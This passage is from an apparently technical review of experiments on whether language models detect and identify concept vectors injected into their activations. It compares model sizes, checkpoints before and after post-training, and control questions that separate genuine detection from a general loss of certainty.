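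Both rates were highest at layer 30. Detection was lowest at layer 70, and correct naming was lowest at layer 80. The failed replication ran its main test at layer 84 and further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100, so it covered the layers where the effect was weakest. With a true success rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. The replication also used only two concepts and a version of the model with 8-bit weights. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability, and even weaker evidence that Anthropic's training plays a special role.

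### Locating an injection

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) used a test that avoids yes-or-no answers. They gave a model several numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They then repeated the trial with the injection in each of the other sentences. Neither a general push towards "yes" nor a preference for a particular number can help the model on this test.

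Guessing among five sentences would give 20% accuracy. At the best layer and strength, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored about 65% and 88%, while the 1-billion-parameter model scored no better than chance. All the Gemma 4 models tested also beat chance, including the smallest, which has about 2 billion parameters. Accuracy generally rose with size, so scale seems to help on this task, but the ability appears in far smaller models than the early results suggested.

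Performance also depends heavily on the settings. In a version with ten sentences, the 3B model averaged 14.4% over all layers and strengths, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, but it reached 100% at its best setting. Testing this model only at a setting that worked in a larger sibling could easily have produced a null result.

Even the 1B model may be sensitive to injections. In a second task, Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked the model which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. A model that ignored the injections would score 50%. The 1B model averaged 30.2%. If each answer counted separately, it tended to choose the weaker injection, which would mean the injections affected its answers.

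A model could also locate the injection by choosing whichever sentence seems odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested a related explanation, that the model chooses a position because of the concept word's meaning alone. Three models located injections among ten positions more often than chance, but accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept words into the text instead of injecting them. This makes word meaning an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out oddness, because a written word can match the injected concept without seeming odd in the same way. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite another group's finding that models which reproduce the detection result can't reliably tell an injection from a matched change to the input.

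### Training small models to detect injections

Small models can learn to locate an injection. Hahami and colleagues trained Llama 1B on examples of this task, and its average accuracy with ten sentences rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. When comparing injection strengths, which they hadn't trained it to do, its best average was 52.2%, just above guessing.

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to report and name injected concepts. On 121 concepts that weren't in the training data, detection rose from 0% to 90.8% in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.6% to 85.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B, with no false positives. DeepSeek 7B reached only 50.0%, so parameter count is a poor predictor of how well a model learns the task.

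These results show that the small models could learn the task, but not that they had the ability before training. Rivera and Africa's Gemma model reliably detected vectors made by other methods only if those vectors pointed in similar directions to the ones in its training data, and it reported random vectors in at most 6% of trials. It seems to have learned to recognise particular directions rather than unusual vectors in general. A model that detects injections without such training may do so differently.

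However, some of the necessary computation may exist before training. Rivera and Africa could predict fairly accurately how the later layers of the untrained Gemma model would transform an injected vector, almost as accurately as for the trained model. They conclude that training redirected an existing computation towards producing a report. An untrained small model may therefore carry the relevant information without using it to answer the question.

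### The same model before post-training

The clearest sibling comparisons in this case hold model size fixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 3 27B before and after post-training. The base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. The post-trained model made no false reports and detected about 39% of injections at the strength used for most of the experiments.

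A floor effect can't explain the base model's null result. Its baseline rate of answering "yes" was 42.3%, so a shift of 2 logits towards "yes" would have raised the rate to about 84%. The null result is therefore more informative than one from a small chat model that almost always answers "no".

Macar and colleagues tested public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to find out which stage of post-training matters. The first checkpoint to detect injections more often than it made false reports was the one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They then trained the checkpoint from just before DPO in several ways.

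| Training added | Detection rate minus false positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |

The model trained on shuffled preferences is an unusually good control because it has the same size and starting weights as the model trained with normal DPO, and went through the same kind of training. Comparing the two therefore gives strong evidence that learning from the preferences caused the change in the score.

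It is weaker evidence that DPO taught the model to detect injections. DPO might instead have given the model a firm habit of answering "no", which an injection disrupts. A base model that says "yes" 42% of the time has no such habit, so becoming less certain in general would hardly change its answers.

The mechanism Macar and colleagues found is compatible with part of this account. In the post-trained Gemma model, certain features, which they call gates, promote the answer "no". Many earlier features respond to injected concepts and suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, so the gates matter for detection. The paper's abstract describes this circuit as absent from base models, but the detailed comparison shows only that the main gate responds substantially more weakly there.

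Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concepts simply push the model towards "yes". If a single direction did this, injecting concept A minus concept B might trigger a report, but injecting the opposite vector shouldn't. Both vectors triggered reports in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, which counts against a single "yes" direction. But a general loss of certainty could produce the same pattern, because disturbances in opposite directions could both weaken a firm "no".

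Even the post-trained model's score understates how much it responds to injections. Removing the direction in its activations that controls refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Two sibling models with different amounts of refusal training could therefore score very differently for reasons unrelated to size.

### Injecting a concept while asking about something else

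To test for a general loss of certainty, a researcher can inject the same vector while asking an unrelated question. Lindsey did this with questions that Claude would normally answer "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. But in Llama 3.1 8B, Hahami and colleagues found that injections shifted the logits for "Did you detect an injected thought?" and for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" almost identically. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the correlation was 0.999 and the average difference was close to zero. The same researchers had earlier reported, in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), that this model named the injected concept 20% of the time, about the same rate as Opus, so a small model's success can mislead researchers as much as its failure can.

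The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* extended the test to 14 open models from five families. Its score is the shift in d on the detection question minus the shift on factual questions whose answer is "no". The average score was 0.013, essentially zero, but some individual scores were large: +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B, +3.27 for Llama-3B, −2.79 for OLMo-7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B. Scores did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Someone who compared only Qwen-1.7B and Qwen-32B could have concluded that the ability disappears as models grow.

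The post proposes that injections pull the difference between "yes" and "no" towards zero, so the most confident answers move furthest. In several models, injections also made answers less certain on questions where "yes" is obviously correct, such as whether the Earth is round. Other models didn't fit the pattern, so this explanation is tentative.

If it is right, the score depends on where the two questions start. *The Logit Experiment* gives the necessary averages for the 32B model.

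| Question | d before | Shift | Probability of "yes" before | Probability of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | −2.4 | +0.72 | 8% | 16% |
| Factual | −8.9 | +3.55 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The factual questions moved much more in logits, which is why the score is −2.83, but the detection question moved more in probabilities. As a share of the distance to zero, the shifts were fairly similar, at 30% and 40%. The negative score is therefore poor evidence that the 32B model is worse at detection than its smaller siblings. A fairer test would use control questions that start from about the same value of d.

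The factual controls in *Latent Introspection* could hide a large shift toward "yes". On questions with an obvious answer, injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. But if such a question starts at log-odds of −11, a shift of 4.4, the largest effect on the detection question with the plain description, would also change the probability by less than 0.2 points. On questions that the model found confusing, where the starting probability was less extreme, the probability changed by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, it changed more on these questions than on the detection question.

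### Mismatched concepts

A mismatched concept makes a better control because the question stays the same. In the 14-model test, each model answered whether it detected a thought about, for example, oceans, after injection of either the vector for oceans or the vector for a very different concept. The starting value of d is identical in both conditions, and any vector of similar strength should reduce the model's certainty by about the same amount. If a model can identify the injected concept, it should answer "yes" more often when that concept matches the one in the question. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

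In a reply to the post, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who wrote *Latent Introspection*, objected that the injection had stayed on while the model answered. This adds noise and makes the model more likely to name the injected concept, whether or not it has recognised anything. In their experiment, they turned the injection off and asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it chose correctly 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Information about some concepts clearly survived in the stored keys and values, but they accept that this doesn't show that the model recognised the concept as injected.

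Lederman and Mahowald found further evidence that detecting an injection and identifying its content are separate. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but at the later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The injected vector apparently helps produce the right word during the answer, after the model has reported that something is unusual.

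The controls also limit the claim about detection. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At layer 30, with the strongest injection, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so the effect at that layer isn't just a tendency to say "yes". A researcher who compared only correct detections across siblings would have missed how much of the effect came from that tendency.

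### Which claims the siblings could support

The comparisons between siblings answered some questions about this ability and left others to controls within each model.

| Claim | Most informative comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training changes how models respond to the detection question | The same model before and after post-training, and with shuffled preferences | Well supported |
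| Only very large models respond to injections | Smaller models tested with logits, several prompts and the location task | Contradicted |
| The ability improves steadily with size | Several sizes of one family, tested separately on each task | Mostly true for locating injections, unsupported for yes-or-no answers |
| Models detect injections instead of merely becoming less certain | Unrelated questions with matched starting values | Unresolved, and probably different between models |
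| Models know which concept someone injected | Matched and mismatched concepts, with the injection off during the answer | Unsupported in the 14-model test, with some evidence that information about the concept survives |

To test whether knowledge of the concept grows with model size, a researcher would need to run the mismatch control on both siblings. Suppose an injection shifts d in the large model by 3.0 when the concepts match and by 1.2 when they don't, while the shifts in the small model are 3.1 and 3.0. Comparing only the matched shifts would show almost no effect of size. But the gap between matched and mismatched shifts is 1.8 in the large model and 0.1 in the small one, which suggests that the large model has more information about what the researcher injected.
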